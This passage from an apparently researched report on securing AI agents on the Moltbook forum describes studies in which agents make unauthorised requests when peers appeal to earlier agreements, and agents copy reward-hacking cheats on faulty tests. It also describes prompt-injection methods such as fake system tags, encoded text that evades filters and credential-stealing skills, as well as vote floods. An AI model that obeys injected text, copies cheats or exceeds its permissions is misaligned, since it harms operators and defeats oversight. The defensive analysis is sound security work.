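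The clearest result is that unauthorised requests became more common when a peer appealed to an earlier agreement. The coordinator had agreed to prepare a briefing with sources and have it checked. In 60 matched pairs of cases, the peer then made the same request for release, ending with either a neutral sentence or an appeal to that agreement as a reason to comply. Unauthorised requests occurred in 26 of 60 cases (43.3%) with the neutral sentence and 58 of 60 (96.7%) with the appeal. The outcome changed in 32 pairs, always toward an unauthorised request. The coordinators' factual conclusions were correct in both versions, so checking the briefing's accuracy would not have caught the problem.

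In a control condition with no earlier agreement, the coordinator made an unauthorised request in all 60 cases. The agreement included a promise to check evidence carefully, so it may have made the agent more cautious, and the appeal may only have cancelled that caution. Boots notes that the control changed the whole preceding conversation, which makes the cause hard to isolate.

Claims of authority had no measurable effect, but the agents were hardly secure against them. Coordinators asked for release in all 60 cases where the user had not approved it, whether or not the peer claimed an official role, so these claims could not raise the rate.

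Boots then compared defences in 80 attack cases and 80 legitimate ones. The system authenticated every peer, so no agent could pretend to be another. With authentication alone, the coordinator made unauthorised requests in 38 attack cases. When it could also see where each report and its claims came from, the number rose to 61. The reason is unclear, but this information evidently did not help the coordinator judge what it was allowed to do.

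A third version gave the coordinator trusted checks of the evidence and instructions to compare each action with the user's permissions. Violations fell to 12 of 80. The checks, the instructions or both could have caused the drop. With each defence, the system completed all 80 legitimate tasks, including 40 that required an approved action, so the improvement did not come from refusing everything. In every version, a program outside the model held the actual permissions and blocked all the unauthorised requests.

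Reminders alone may not be enough. A follow-up study in *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) gave some agents a correction that repeated their current permissions and told them to check each action. In every group that had seen misleading reports, all 90 coordinator decisions still included an unauthorised request. The outside program again blocked these requests.

In the follow-up, 14.4% of the agents' decisions remained wrong when a correction named only the original source, compared with 8.1% when it also named the later reports that relied on that source. Forum moderators could do something similar when correcting a false post by notifying agents about both that post and the posts that repeated it.

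All the agents in both studies ran on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with its reasoning mode switched off. Current frontier models would probably make far fewer unauthorised requests, so the percentages are a poor guide to how agents using those models would behave. Boots also used structured briefing tasks rather than an open forum. The comparison between defences is more informative than the rates, particularly the finding that a known sender and visible sources gave little protection.

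### How misconduct spreads without instructions

Agents can also copy harmful behaviour without being asked. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that it could pass only by breaking the rules. Vaid did not test prompt injection, and the study's rates don't apply to it, because cheating helped the agents pass the test, whereas an injected instruction usually benefits only the attacker.

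When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, and results varied widely between models. In all 84 cases in which Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test and did not copy the cheat.

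Vaid's results suggest that a platform should hide a harmful post instead of leaving it up with a warning label. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a rejected cheat in the record cheated anyway. Vaid did not test whether removing the rejected cheats would have helped.

Early warnings from other agents may also help. After a teammate warned about the faulty test, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one that the record marked as accepted. If agents treat upvotes as a similar sign of approval, a warning will help most before a harmful post becomes popular. The heartbeat experiments by Zhang and colleagues fit this idea, because the comments that weakened a false post's influence expressed doubt about it.

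### Comparing the defences

A defender can try to keep hostile text away from the model, change how the model interprets it, or limit what the model's decisions can do.

| Defence | What still gets through | Cost to legitimate work |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering posts | New wording, encoded text and false claims that contain no instruction | Blocks some warnings and security discussions |
| Marking posts as untrusted | Persuasive requests and forged markings | Small |
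| Restricting tools | Misuse of the remaining tools and false claims saved to memory | The agent can't act on some useful posts |
| Checking permission outside the model | Harmful use of permitted actions and bad advice | Some actions wait for approval |

### Filtering posts

A filter checks posts for signs of an injection, such as a demand to ignore earlier instructions, and removes or flags those that contain them. It can run on the platform, where it protects every agent, or in an agent's software, where it also covers email and web pages.

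Filters work best against crude attacks, which the agents in Zenity's tests mostly ignored anyway. The stories that worked better contained little that a filter could recognise. Attackers can also get past pattern-based rules by encoding their text, according to *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026). More sophisticated defences have also performed poorly. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) cites a joint evaluation by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, in which attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 proposed defences.

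False alarms are a particular problem on a forum for agents, because its members often discuss security. *Agents in the Wild* found that 13.6% of posts touched on security and attacks. An agent that warns others about an injection may quote it, and a simple filter would remove the warning along with the attack. A broad definition of harm leads to more false alarms. If Moltbook had deleted everything that 10a Labs classed as harmful, about 92% of the deleted posts would not have been in the malicious category.

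It is therefore better to automatically block only clear technical attacks and to hide doubtful posts until somebody reviews them. Review has to be quick, or the discussion will have moved on.

### Marking posts as untrusted

Agent software can enclose each post in markers and tell the model to treat everything inside as information from a stranger, not as instructions. This takes almost no effort and removes no content.

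The group-chat attacks in LivePI show how much harm is possible without a clear boundary. A label marking that boundary helps only if the model acts on it. In one of Vaid's experiments, cheating by GPT-4.1 fell from 86% to 80% when a note said that the shared record was for information only. In Boots's first study, information about the sources of reports was followed by more violations. Neither experiment tested labels on forum posts, and models trained to respect such boundaries may do better.

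Attackers can also imitate the markers. The cryptocurrency thief on Moltbook used fake tags to make a post look like official instructions. The software should remove anything in a post that resembles its own markers, or use markers that contain a new random string each time. It should also keep the "untrusted" label when the agent saves a post to memory.

### Restricting tools

An operator can limit the damage by giving the agent that reads Moltbook only the tools it needs there, such as those for reading, posting and voting. If the agent can't reach a wallet, an email account or the command line, an injection can't make it use them, even if the model follows the injected instructions.

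Even after the operator removes some of its tools, a hijacked agent can use the rest to upvote the attacker's posts, repeat the injection to others or publish anything private in its context. The operator should therefore also keep API keys and personal files out of that context.

The drawback is that the agent can no longer do much with what it learns. For example, an agent that reads about a security update can't install it. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* notes the same trade-off in other tests, where filtering tools reduced the amount of useful work.

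One compromise is to use two agents. A restricted agent reads the forum and passes short reports to a second agent, which has more tools but never sees the original posts. If the reports can contain only fixed fields, such as a package name and version number, they leave little room for an injected instruction. A false version number would still get through, so the second agent should check it against the developer's own website.

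Keeping heartbeats and the operator's conversations in separate sessions helps for the same reason. In February, OpenClaw's developers proposed deleting heartbeats from the session's history if they found nothing important. Zhang and colleagues point out in the heartbeat study that this doesn't remove the underlying risk, because heartbeats and conversations still share a session.

### Checking permission outside the model

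The agent can keep more of its tools if a separate program checks each action against the operator's rules before it happens. Posts can influence which actions the model proposes, but they can't change the rules as long as the agent can't edit them.

Zhao and colleagues built a defence of this kind for OpenClaw. A filter flags suspicious text. When the model requests a tool, a second program checks the tool, the details of the request and whether suspicious text has entered the session. It then allows the action, blocks it or asks a person. With GPT-5.3-Codex, 46 of the 169 attacks succeeded without the defence and none with it.

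The program interrupted only 1% of the agent's tool requests during routine work. In a set of 123 tasks, the agent made 899 requests, of which the program sent eight to a person and blocked one.

These results are encouraging but probably overstate how well the rules would work in practice. The researchers designed the rules for the types of attack in their own test and tried them with only one model. The custom rules did not cover many of the tools in the routine tasks, and stricter rules would cause more interruptions. The success rate of zero also counts an attack as stopped if the program paused it for approval, so it depends on the person refusing. Someone who has to approve dozens of requests a day may stop reading them carefully.

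Boots recommends checking the exact action, its details and who will carry it out against the permission the user actually gave. An earlier agreement between agents or a message that says "approved" should never extend that permission. For an agent on Moltbook, an operator could begin with rules like these:

- The agent may read, vote and comment without approval, up to a daily limit. The program scans outgoing posts for API keys and private information.
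- It may open links only to websites on a list. Other links wait for approval, which would have prevented most visits of the kind Zenity logged.
- It needs approval to change its personality, instructions or long-term memory after it has read the feed.
- It needs approval for every payment, new email recipient and command that installs software. The request shows the person the exact recipient, amount or package, and not only the agent's description of it.
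- If nobody is available during a heartbeat, the request waits and expires after a day.

Permission checks have two main gaps. An agent can misuse an action that the rules allow, for example by recommending a dangerous software version in an ordinary comment. It can also give its operator bad advice without using a tool. If she asks which version to install and the agent repeats a false post, the permission check has nothing to block. She is more likely to notice the error if the agent tells her that the recommendation came from Moltbook, and she should confirm it elsewhere before she approves the installation.

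## Protecting the instruction files agents download

Even if an operator restricts what her agent does with strangers' posts, attackers can still target it through text it is meant to obey, such as the instruction files it downloads from Moltbook.

The installation commands that Willison quoted in January saved four files on the operator's machine: skill.md, the heartbeat.md checklist, a messaging guide and a short metadata file. The commands did not check a hash or a signature. The agent also added an instruction to its own task list to fetch heartbeat.md again on later visits and follow it.

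The saved files can change too. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *moltbook* (2026), a February audit of one published copy of the skill, found instructions to check periodically for new versions and overwrite the old ones. An operator would not see the new text unless she looked for it.

### One changed file and one changed post

A changed heartbeat.md reaches every agent that follows the routine, whatever the agent reads on the forum, whereas a post reaches only the agents that request it. Most posts also soon drop out of view.

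The agent also has more reason to obey the file. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured the text that one Moltbook agent's model received at each step. A typical 200-token post (a token is a word or part of one) made up less than 0.8% of that text, and the downloaded instructions made up only about 2%, or 500 tokens. The instructions' influence therefore can't come from their length. It comes mainly from the agent's task list, which presents them as something to follow. A capable model might still refuse an openly harmful line, so a careful intruder would disguise it as a routine step.

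A post usually affects an agent only during the visit in which the agent reads it. In the agent that Dube and colleagues inspected, posts did not enter long-term memory unless the agent chose to save them. But the agent downloads heartbeat.md again on every cycle, so a harmful line in that file keeps working until the platform removes it. The effect can continue even after removal if the line makes the agent change its own files. *MalSkillBench* (2026) describes a similar case, a skill called project-init. After a single use, every later session fetched and ran the attacker's code, even if the user never invoked the skill again.

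### Did the skill file put "my human" into posts?

Moltbook's skill file listed suggested topics for posts, including "share something you helped your human with today". Li found the phrase "my human" in 17.2% of posts before the breach and 4.4% after the restart. Li attributes the drop to the shutdown temporarily disrupting the platform's suggestions, which would mean that one line in the file had shaped the wording of thousands of posts.

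The fall in "my human" is weak evidence for this. Li gives no record of the disruption, such as a copy of the file without the prompt. The five other themes in the study also became rarer, by factors from 1.55 for secret languages to 7.22 for hostility to humans, and Li does not attribute any of those declines to the skill file. "My human" fell by a factor of 3.9, which is within that range.

The mix of posts had also changed. Social posts, such as greetings and personal updates, fell by 59.8%, while promotional content rose from 20.1% to 28.0% of posts. Agents probably use "my human" mostly in social posts. If they had used it only there, and equally often before and after, the loss of social posts would by itself have cut the figure from 17.2% to about 6.9%, which is four-fifths of the fall. That assumption is too simple to be true, but the estimate shows that the file may account for little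 of the fall.

Few agents followed the file's prompts closely. Only 2.46% of posts matched any of its suggestions, and 0.33% told a story about helping "my human". The phrase "my human" was far more common than these stories, so agents may also have picked it up from each other or their operators, though the file could still have introduced it.

A better test would compare the same agents before and after a dated change to the file. Zerhoudi and colleagues came closer to this by comparing archived snapshots, which gives much better evidence that the files steer agents.

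### One credential stealer among 286 skills

OpenClaw users share skills through ClawHub, a public registry first called ClawdHub. A widely repeated claim is that one of its 286 skills was a credential stealer. The number comes from a Moltbook post of 30 January, which Dube and colleagues reproduce in part. An agent wrote that "Rufio" had scanned every skill with YARA rules, which search files for patterns typical of malware. The agent reported that one skill posed as a weather tool, read the file where an agent kept its secrets and sent them to an outside address.

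Specter (2026), in *Credential Stealer Found Hidden in ClawdHub Skill Library*, repeated the count the same day and identified the poster as eudaemon_0. The figure therefore comes from one agent's account of someone else's scan.

It was probably too low even then. OpenSourceMalware's *clawdbot skills ganked your crypto* lists four malicious skills published from 27 to 29 January. Many of the attacks its team found appeared as plain text in a skill's first paragraph. They relied on persuasion, so rules designed to recognise harmful code could have missed them.

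Later counts covered many more skills. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines a ClawHub snapshot from April and cites earlier audits by the security companies Koi Security and Snyk. *MalSkills* (2026) covers seven registries, and *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites another study of public registries.

| Count | Skills examined | Confirmed or reported malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
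| Koi Security | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Snyk | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| Zhao, Wang and colleagues | 66,157 | 627 | 0.95% |
| *MalSkills* | 150,108 | 400 | 0.27% |
| Study cited by *SKILLLITE* | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |

A few prolific publishers explain much of the spread. According to *SkillSieve* (2026), 335 of Koi's 341 skills belonged to one campaign, ClawHavoc. Two accounts published 552 of the 627 skills in the April snapshot. Without these skills, Koi's count falls to six in 2,857 and the April count to 75 in 66,157, or roughly one or two per thousand.

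That low background rate is only partly reassuring, because attackers work to get their skills chosen. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that the ClawHavoc publishers imitated the names of popular skills and inflated their own skills' download counts and ratings. Publishing required only a skill file and an account more than a week old. By 5 February, investigators had linked at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts. The skills stole API keys, browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

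In *Built on ClawHub, Spread on Moltbook*, Somalkar and Regalado (2026) found that some attackers also used invented agent personas to promote malicious skills on Moltbook. None of the counts measures how many agents installed such a skill.

ClawHub has removed most of the known cases. By 15 July, only 23 of the 627 were still identifiable in its registry, 19 of them labelled "malicious". But between February and May, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five new malicious skills that had got past ClawHub's scanners and were not blocked. One contained 22 megabytes of padding, which made its file too large for many scanners to process.

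### Pinning a file by its hash

Pinning means accepting only one exact version of a file, identified by its hash. Suppose the operator of patchwatch, the example agent from earlier, pins Moltbook's heartbeat file. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

1. On Monday she reads heartbeat.md and approves it. Her software records the hash, 7ac1, in a settings file that patchwatch can't edit.

2. At each heartbeat, a small program downloads the file, computes its hash and compares the two before the language model sees any of the text.

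3. On Wednesday an intruder on Moltbook's web server adds a line that asks agents to send their API keys to a new "verification service". The file's hash is now b94e.

4. The program finds that b94e doesn't match 7ac1. It rejects the file, alerts the operator and gives patchwatch the copy from Monday.

On Friday evening, Moltbook publishes a repaired file that warns agents never to send their keys to the false service. The program rejects this file too, because its hash (20df) is different and a hash doesn't show whether a change is a repair or an attack. If the operator is away for 48 hours, patchwatch goes through 96 heartbeats without the warning, and a post that repeats the intruder's request might still fool it.

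Moltbook's skill file seems to have gained a warning that tells agents never to send their key to any other domain. The warning appears near the top of the copy in Implexa's *agent nou*. The copy in skills.sh's *Moltbook* has no warning at the same point, and is probably older because its file list lacks the messaging guide. An agent pinned to that version would have missed the warning until somebody approved the update.

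The operator could instead set patchwatch to stay off Moltbook whenever the file changes. That is usually safer, since missing a weekend on a forum does little harm. But an intruder could keep every agent with this setting off the site by adding a single space to the file.

A pin also protects only the file it covers. If an operator pins skill.md, but that file directs the agent to an unpinned heartbeat.md, an intruder can change heartbeat.md instead. ClawHub's *Molt Skills* (2026), an automated review of another copy of the Moltbook skill, raised this problem and advised users to pin or separately review the remote files, which were not part of the package it reviewed.

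Unit 42 found a skill, money-radar, that exploited the same gap. It offered financial advice and fetched a list of products from its publisher's website on every use. The publisher could change the recommendations without editing the skill file, so the file's hash would still have matched.

Automatic updates can undo pinning. skills.sh's *auto updater* describes a skill that updates all the others every day. The update command can also list available updates without installing them, which is better for operators who pin files.

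### Signing releases

Signed releases remove most of the delay. Moltbook would sign each version of its files, and agents' software would accept any new version with a valid signature. Patchwatch would then reject Wednesday's altered file and accept Friday's repair at its next heartbeat.

Signing the instruction files works only if Moltbook keeps the private key off the web server, where an intruder could use it. Each release also needs a version number and an expiry date inside the signed text. Otherwise an intruder could serve an old release with a known flaw, or keep agents on the current one indefinitely, because the signature would still be valid.

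As with agent cards, a valid signature doesn't show that the signer is honest. Moltbook's owner could sign a harmful file, and the ClawHavoc accounts could have signed their skills.

### Reviewing changes before agents accept them

Someone therefore has to review what changed. They should compare the old and new versions side by side and check both the scripts and the instructions, because either can look harmless alone. Zhao, Wang and colleagues give the example of a presentation-editing skill whose instructions require a "backup" after each edit. The backup script uploads the presentation to a stranger's server.

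Their own scanner handles such cases by translating the instructions into simple program steps and tracing data from those steps into the scripts. In tests on 234 skills, it caught 95.2% of the malicious ones on average, and 80.2% of its alarms were correct. Across the whole registry, it flagged 2,473 skills, but manual review confirmed only about a quarter of them as malicious.

The scanners already running on ClawHub perform worse, though against a broader standard. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that the three scanners disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills they had all checked. Two human reviewers judged a sample from 276 skills, flagging anything that deserved a closer look, not only malware. The scanners caught between 22% and 61% of what the reviewers flagged. The reviewers would have flagged 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged.

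A scanner's approval is thus a poor reason to install an update without reading it. Heartbeat files are short enough for an operator to read, and she can delay minor updates for a day or two in case others find a problem. Moltbook could require two employees to sign urgent fixes, so that one stolen key or dishonest employee isn't enough to release a change.

### Listing the permissions a skill needs

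A permission list states what a skill may use. Moltbook's list could allow only connections to www.moltbook.com and use of the agent's Moltbook key. The agent's software has to enforce the list, since a malicious publisher can write a false one. If the software had enforced such a list, the weather skill from January could have fetched a forecast but not opened the file of secrets.

Few skills declare the privileges they need. Xiong and Zhang searched 64,324 skills for signs of 12 kinds of privilege, such as running commands or reading credentials, and found at least one in 85% of them. Only 450 of the 153,986 matches came from fields where a skill can declare a privilege, and the rest came from searching the text. ClawHub's review of the Moltbook copy found that the skill needs an API key that its metadata doesn't list.

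Permission lists work well with signed releases. The software can install a signed update automatically if its permissions stay the same, and ask the operator to approve it if it requests more. This check would not have stopped money-radar, which could skew its advice with access to only one website.

### Chains of vouching

The post that reported the count of 286 also proposed signed skills, permission lists, community audits and "isnad chains", which record who wrote a skill, who audited it and who vouches for it. In Islamic scholarship, an isnad is the list of people who passed on a hadith, a report of what Muhammad said or did. Scholars judge the report partly by the reliability of each person on the list.

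The post doesn't specify a protocol, but signatures could implement its idea. Moltbook would sign the hash of each new heartbeat file. An auditor would sign a statement with the same hash, the date and what she had checked. Someone the operator trusts would sign another statement vouching for the auditor. The operator's software could then require, for example, two audits from people within two vouching steps of someone the operator trusts. Each audit has to include the exact hash, or a publisher could get a harmless version approved and attach that approval to a harmful one.

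The main difficulty is finding people to vouch for skills. In June 2026, 78% of ClawHub's listings had neither a star nor a comment, so most skills would probably start with no endorsements in their chains. Attackers could fill their own chains with fake accounts that vouch for one another, much as ClawHavoc's publishers inflated their ratings. Chains therefore have to begin with people the operator chose herself, and she should give little weight to the number of endorsements.

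Honest auditors can also make mistakes. Rufio's scan was a community audit of the kind the post called for, and it probably missed several malicious skills. A signed record of the rules and the hashes of all 286 files would have let someone else repeat the scan and check whether it had missed any.

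## Limiting false accounts, flooding and vote manipulation

Fake endorsements can promote posts as well as skills. An ordinary Moltbook account can comment and vote, so someone who registers a thousand accounts can pass for a thousand agents. This is a Sybil attack, in which one party runs many false accounts that appear to be independent participants. Many operators openly run several agents, so a platform needs to limit what many accounts can do together without treating everyone who runs more than one agent as a fraud.

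### Agents, owners and active accounts

At the end of January 2026, Moltbook advertised 1.5 million agents, while its database listed about 17,000 owners. Wiz found that a simple loop could register millions of agents because Moltbook did not limit the registration rate.

The average of 88 agents per owner is a poor measure of how many agents a typical owner had, because it includes the accounts that Nagli had his own agent register in bulk. Many other accounts may have had no owner, since claiming an agent was optional. The ratio was much lower among agents visible on the site. *MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) covers 11,874 agents collected from Moltbook's public pages and 9,019 linked X accounts, or at most 1.3 agents per X account.

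In June, about 207,000 of Moltbook's 2.9 million registered agents, or one in 14, were verified. Even fewer take part. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* observed 175,036 agents up to 29 March, and De Marzo and colleagues had counted 184,909 active agents by 6 October. More than nine in ten registered accounts have apparently never posted or commented.

These silent accounts could still matter if the platform accepts their votes. The verified total can also exceed the number of people behind it, because one person can control several X accounts.

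### The floods of 31 January

On 31 January, the accounts Hackerclaw and thehackerman published 7,179 posts, about a sixth of the nearly 43,000 a day that Li reports around then. 10a Labs describes their two campaigns in *When Agents Talk* and thinks a single operator probably controlled both accounts.

The first campaign began with one test post at 04:24 UTC. The rate reached 199 posts in a minute at 15:49 and 4,999 in a minute at 16:06. The posts offered "Karma for Karma" and called for "No more humans". The second campaign's 1,884 posts contained a cheerful greeting to the community, but also a prompt injection that imitated system instructions and tried to make readers upvote and follow. If the injection worked, other people's agents voted for the attacker, and a search for false accounts would have missed them.

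10a Labs treats the floods as automated posting through agent accounts. However, the exposed database still accepted direct writes that day, so the operator might have inserted the posts there. In that case, no limit in Moltbook's API would have stopped them. The last burst came at 20:53, further evidence that the site did not shut down at 17:35.

### Four accounts and a third of the comments

Li found that four accounts wrote 131,399 (32.4%) of the 405,707 comments in an early sample. Almost all of their comments with readable timestamps were posted on 5 February. They mostly commented on posts with fewer than ten upvotes, and did so about 12 minutes after the post appeared, compared with 2.4 hours for other commenters.

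The four accounts' share of comments depends heavily on the sample. Li puts the site's total at 3.86 million comments by 10 February, so their 131,399 comments could be as little as 3.4% of it, which is still a lot for so few accounts.

Li argues that one person controlled all four accounts. On 877 posts, at least two of them commented, with a median gap of 12 seconds, as if a script were working through the accounts in turn. But the comments were less repetitive than Li had expected from a single operator. The average similarity between comments by the same account was 0.157 for these four, compared with 0.258 for ordinary accounts (higher numbers mean more similar text). Li concludes that there were either several operators or one system with deliberately varied prompts.

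A single operator could plausibly run all four accounts, but the similarity and timing of their comments don't prove it. Comments from different accounts in the group were about as similar (0.160) as comments from the same account, which fits one program writing for all four. Unrelated programs that reply to many different posts could produce the same result. They could also comment within seconds of each other if they all watched the list of new posts, and on Moltbook about half of first comments arrive within a minute. Moltbook could probably settle the question by comparing the accounts' network addresses and owners.

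The four accounts' share of comments fell to 0.5% after 5 February. Li credits a platform intervention but doesn't say what it was. Other accounts partly took their place, including one that posted 8,337 comments in about ten hours. In Li's full data set, 39% of comments had no author name, so outsiders could not have checked whether those authors kept to any limit.

### What volume does to a forum

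At each heartbeat, agents read a list of the 15 newest posts. During the largest flood, about 83 posts arrived each second, so a genuine post would have stayed on that list for less than a fifth of a second. After the flood, new posts arriving at that day's average rate would have pushed the spam off the list in about half a minute.

A slow flood does more damage. Moltbook later received about 10,000 posts a day, or seven a minute. An attacker who added another seven posts a minute would fill about half the list for as long as the campaign ran.

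The vote-based ranking is easy to influence because agents cast so few votes. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 53.9% of posts had no upvotes, and that there were only 6 downvotes for every 1,000 upvotes. Five false accounts can therefore lift a post above most others, and hardly anyone will vote it down.

Early upvotes can also attract more upvotes. In the same data, a post's upvote count was almost uncorrelated with its length (0.063) but moderately correlated with its number of comments (0.317). Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that early upvotes make a post more visible, which brings comments and then more upvotes. A correlation cannot establish that order, but they cite a 2013 randomised experiment on a human platform in which one upvote made further upvotes 32% more likely.

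Karma is an even poorer guide to merit. The agent with the most karma in their data had about 235,000 points and only four posts. A record that Wiz published from the exposed database showed 502,223 karma and 18 followers. False votes or direct edits to the database could explain such scores, so an agent that trusts authors with high karma may be trusting authors whose karma was inflated.

Apparent agreement is the easiest signal to fake. The median Moltbook thread with any comments has two commenters, so three false accounts would usually be the majority. In the heartbeat experiments described earlier, unanimous comments increased agents' belief in a false post more than a moderator's name did.

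Ordinary voting offers some resistance to coordinated promotion. *Agents in the Wild*, by Zhang and colleagues, describes how clusters of puppet accounts promoted minting a cryptocurrency token called CLAW, a term that appeared 28,639 times in a data set of 137,485 posts. The campaign reached that size even though agents gave cryptocurrency posts lower scores than other posts.

### Measuring coordinated engagement

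Mukherjee and colleagues tried to estimate how much coordination increases attention. Their data set covers 57,465 posts and 101,500 comments from 28 January to 26 February. They defined a coordination episode as at least five agents commenting on or upvoting the same item within ten minutes, and found 5,479 such episodes on posts. The average episode involved almost nine agents and lasted four minutes.

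They compared these posts with others made in the same submolt at about the same time. Posts with an episode received about six times as much engagement in their first five days. These posts also had 3.4 times the exposure in the snapshots of Moltbook's feeds that the researchers took roughly twice a day.

The first ratio is partly a result of the method, because the comments and votes that make up an episode also count as engagement. A good post can also attract five agents in ten minutes without any coordination. When the researchers excluded accounts linked to the platform's own systems, the ratios fell to 4.7 for engagement and 2.0 for exposure. The data may also contain errors, because the 13 episodes on comments averaged 4.15 agents, which is impossible if each had at least five.

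Mukherjee and colleagues present the results as associations. They also describe their labels as weak; the labels rely partly on Moltbook's own spam flags. MoltGraph is therefore more useful for developing detection methods than for estimating how much of Moltbook's activity is fake.

### Rate limits

If a platform let each account post once every 30 minutes, an attacker would need at least 4,999 accounts to publish 4,999 posts in one minute. Over a day, 105 accounts would be enough, because each could post 48 times. Over a week, 15 would be enough. Holding half of the newest-posts list by posting seven times a minute would take about 210 accounts.

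With a rate limit, an attacker must therefore either use many accounts or run the campaign slowly. The limit is easy to implement, rarely affects honest agents, and gives moderators time to react. It is much less effective against false votes, because each account needs to vote only once on a post.

The server has to enforce posting limits, and there is reason to check that it does. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found an author with 6,384 posts in 15 days, when a limit of one post every 30 minutes would have allowed 720. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents' behaviour changed immediately when Moltbook imposed hard limits.

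Limits should also apply to each owner and to all new accounts together, since an attacker can get around a per-account limit by adding more accounts. A check for repeated text would have caught much of the January flood, but a language model can now reword each copy for very little money.

### Owner verification and limits per owner

Verification raises the price of an account only if the platform also limits how many agents each owner may have. The table shows what the 4,999 accounts needed for a one-minute flood would cost under different rules. It assumes that an attacker can get an X account with a working email address for $1 and pay someone $50 to pass a legal identity check. These prices are illustrative, not market quotes.

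| Agents allowed per owner | Owners needed | Cost with X verification | Cost with identity checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | $1 | $50 |
| 88 | 57 | $57 | $2,850 |
| 5 | 1,000 | $1,000 | $50,000 |
| 1 | 4,999 | $4,999 | $249,950 |

If the platform lets unverified agents post, the attacker pays nothing. An attacker who spreads the posts over a day needs only 21 owners for the 105 accounts, at five agents each. This costs $21 with X verification or $1,050 with identity checks.

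Manipulating votes is cheap too. Zenity estimated that a new post would have needed about 1,100 upvotes to reach the top ten of Moltbook's Hot ranking. At five agents per owner, that takes 220 owners, which would cost $220 with X verification. The attacker can reuse the same accounts on other posts until somebody bans them.

Identity checks will also put off some honest operators, who won't want to hand over a passport to run a hobby agent. The platform would have to protect the documents, and Moltbook has a poor record of protecting email addresses. A milder rule would let anyone register and post at a limited rate, but count votes only from agents with a verified owner and cap the number of voting agents per owner at perhaps three or five. Owners who need more could apply for an exception and label their agents as belonging together.

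Any limit per owner depends on accurate ownership records. MoltGraph lists the same X username for the ten agents whose posts drew the most discussion, including eudaemon_0 and Clawd Clawderberg. One person may have owned them all, but the shared name could also be a placeholder or an error in the data. A platform that used such records to enforce a limit might suspend its most popular agents by mistake.

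### The reverse CAPTCHA

An ordinary CAPTCHA sets a task that is easy for people and hard for software. In early February 2026, Moltbook introduced the arithmetic puzzle described earlier, which is meant to do the opposite by admitting software and keeping people out.

A made-up example is "A lob^ster has twen-ty th]ree shells and loses sev/en". According to the instructions in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, the agent removes the symbols, finds the two numbers and the operation, and returns the answer to two decimal places, which is 16.00 in this example.

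A person can get past the puzzle by giving it to a language model. She writes a post herself, and a short script sends it to Moltbook, passes the puzzle to the model and returns the answer. Moltbook receives exactly what it would have received from an agent. A correct answer does not show who wrote the post or how many other accounts the same person runs. With five minutes to answer, a patient person could also solve the puzzle by hand.

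*When Agents Talk* lists the activity of the two campaigns of 31 January as support for the claim that a few actors can bypass verification. The claim is almost certainly true, but these campaigns are not evidence for it because, as the paper acknowledges, they took place before Moltbook introduced this check.

Puzzles can still add a small cost to each action. *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates* (2025) proposes challenges that take a website little computation to create and check but take an automated visitor much more to solve. The site can adjust the difficulty so that light users hardly notice while heavy traffic becomes expensive. If a model solves Moltbook's puzzle for a tenth of a cent, 4,999 posts cost the attacker about $5. Harder puzzles would raise that cost, but they would raise the cost per post equally for honest agents. Puzzles therefore work best if their difficulty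 rises with the number of actions per owner.

The check can also lock out genuine agents. *Autoreflection* (2026) reports that Moltbook briefly suspended eudaemon_0, one of its best-known agents, for failing a challenge.

### Votes weighted by standing

A platform can give more weight to votes from accounts with a good record, so that a thousand new accounts have little effect. Karma is a poor measure of an account's record because false accounts can upvote each other. Better measures include the account's age, whether its owner is verified, and whether its past votes agreed with moderators' later decisions.

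Community Notes, X's system for users to write and rate corrections to posts, gives some idea of how well such weighting resists manipulation. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) simulated attacks on a reimplementation of the system's main scoring model, using 10,000 unpublished notes. The table shows how often a coordinated group could get a note published.

| Accounts in the group | New accounts | Accounts with a rating history |
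|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | 2.1% | 4.0% |
| Up to 10 | 32.1% | 18.3% |
| Up to 20 | 69.5% | 66.5% |

The simulation assumed a worst case for new accounts, in which the attacker could choose which side of the usual divide among raters they appeared to be on. That may be why ten new accounts did better than ten established ones. Small groups mostly failed, but groups of twenty succeeded about two-thirds of the time, whether the accounts were new or established. *Needs More Ratings* proposes an additional publishing rule that new accounts cannot influence under its normal settings. A forum could similarly give new accounts no weight in its rankings for their first few weeks.

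An attacker can respond by preparing accounts in advance, or by buying votes from accounts that already have standing. Vote buying happened on Steemit, a social network that rewarded popular posts with cryptocurrency. *Incentivized Blockchain-based Social Media Platforms* (2019) looked for payments that contained only a link to the sender's recent post and were followed within a week by the recipient's vote for that post. It found 2.9 million such payments, or 16% of all transfers on the network. The busiest seller made 113,068 of these trades and earned nearly $1 million.

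Votes on Moltbook don't earn authors money, so there is less incentive to manipulate them. But weighting votes by reputation would give attackers a reason to buy a respected agent's vote or steal its API key, so the platform should cap the weight of any single vote. Weighting also leaves honest newcomers with little say, which is easier to justify for the front page than for a small submolt.

### Detecting coordinated timing

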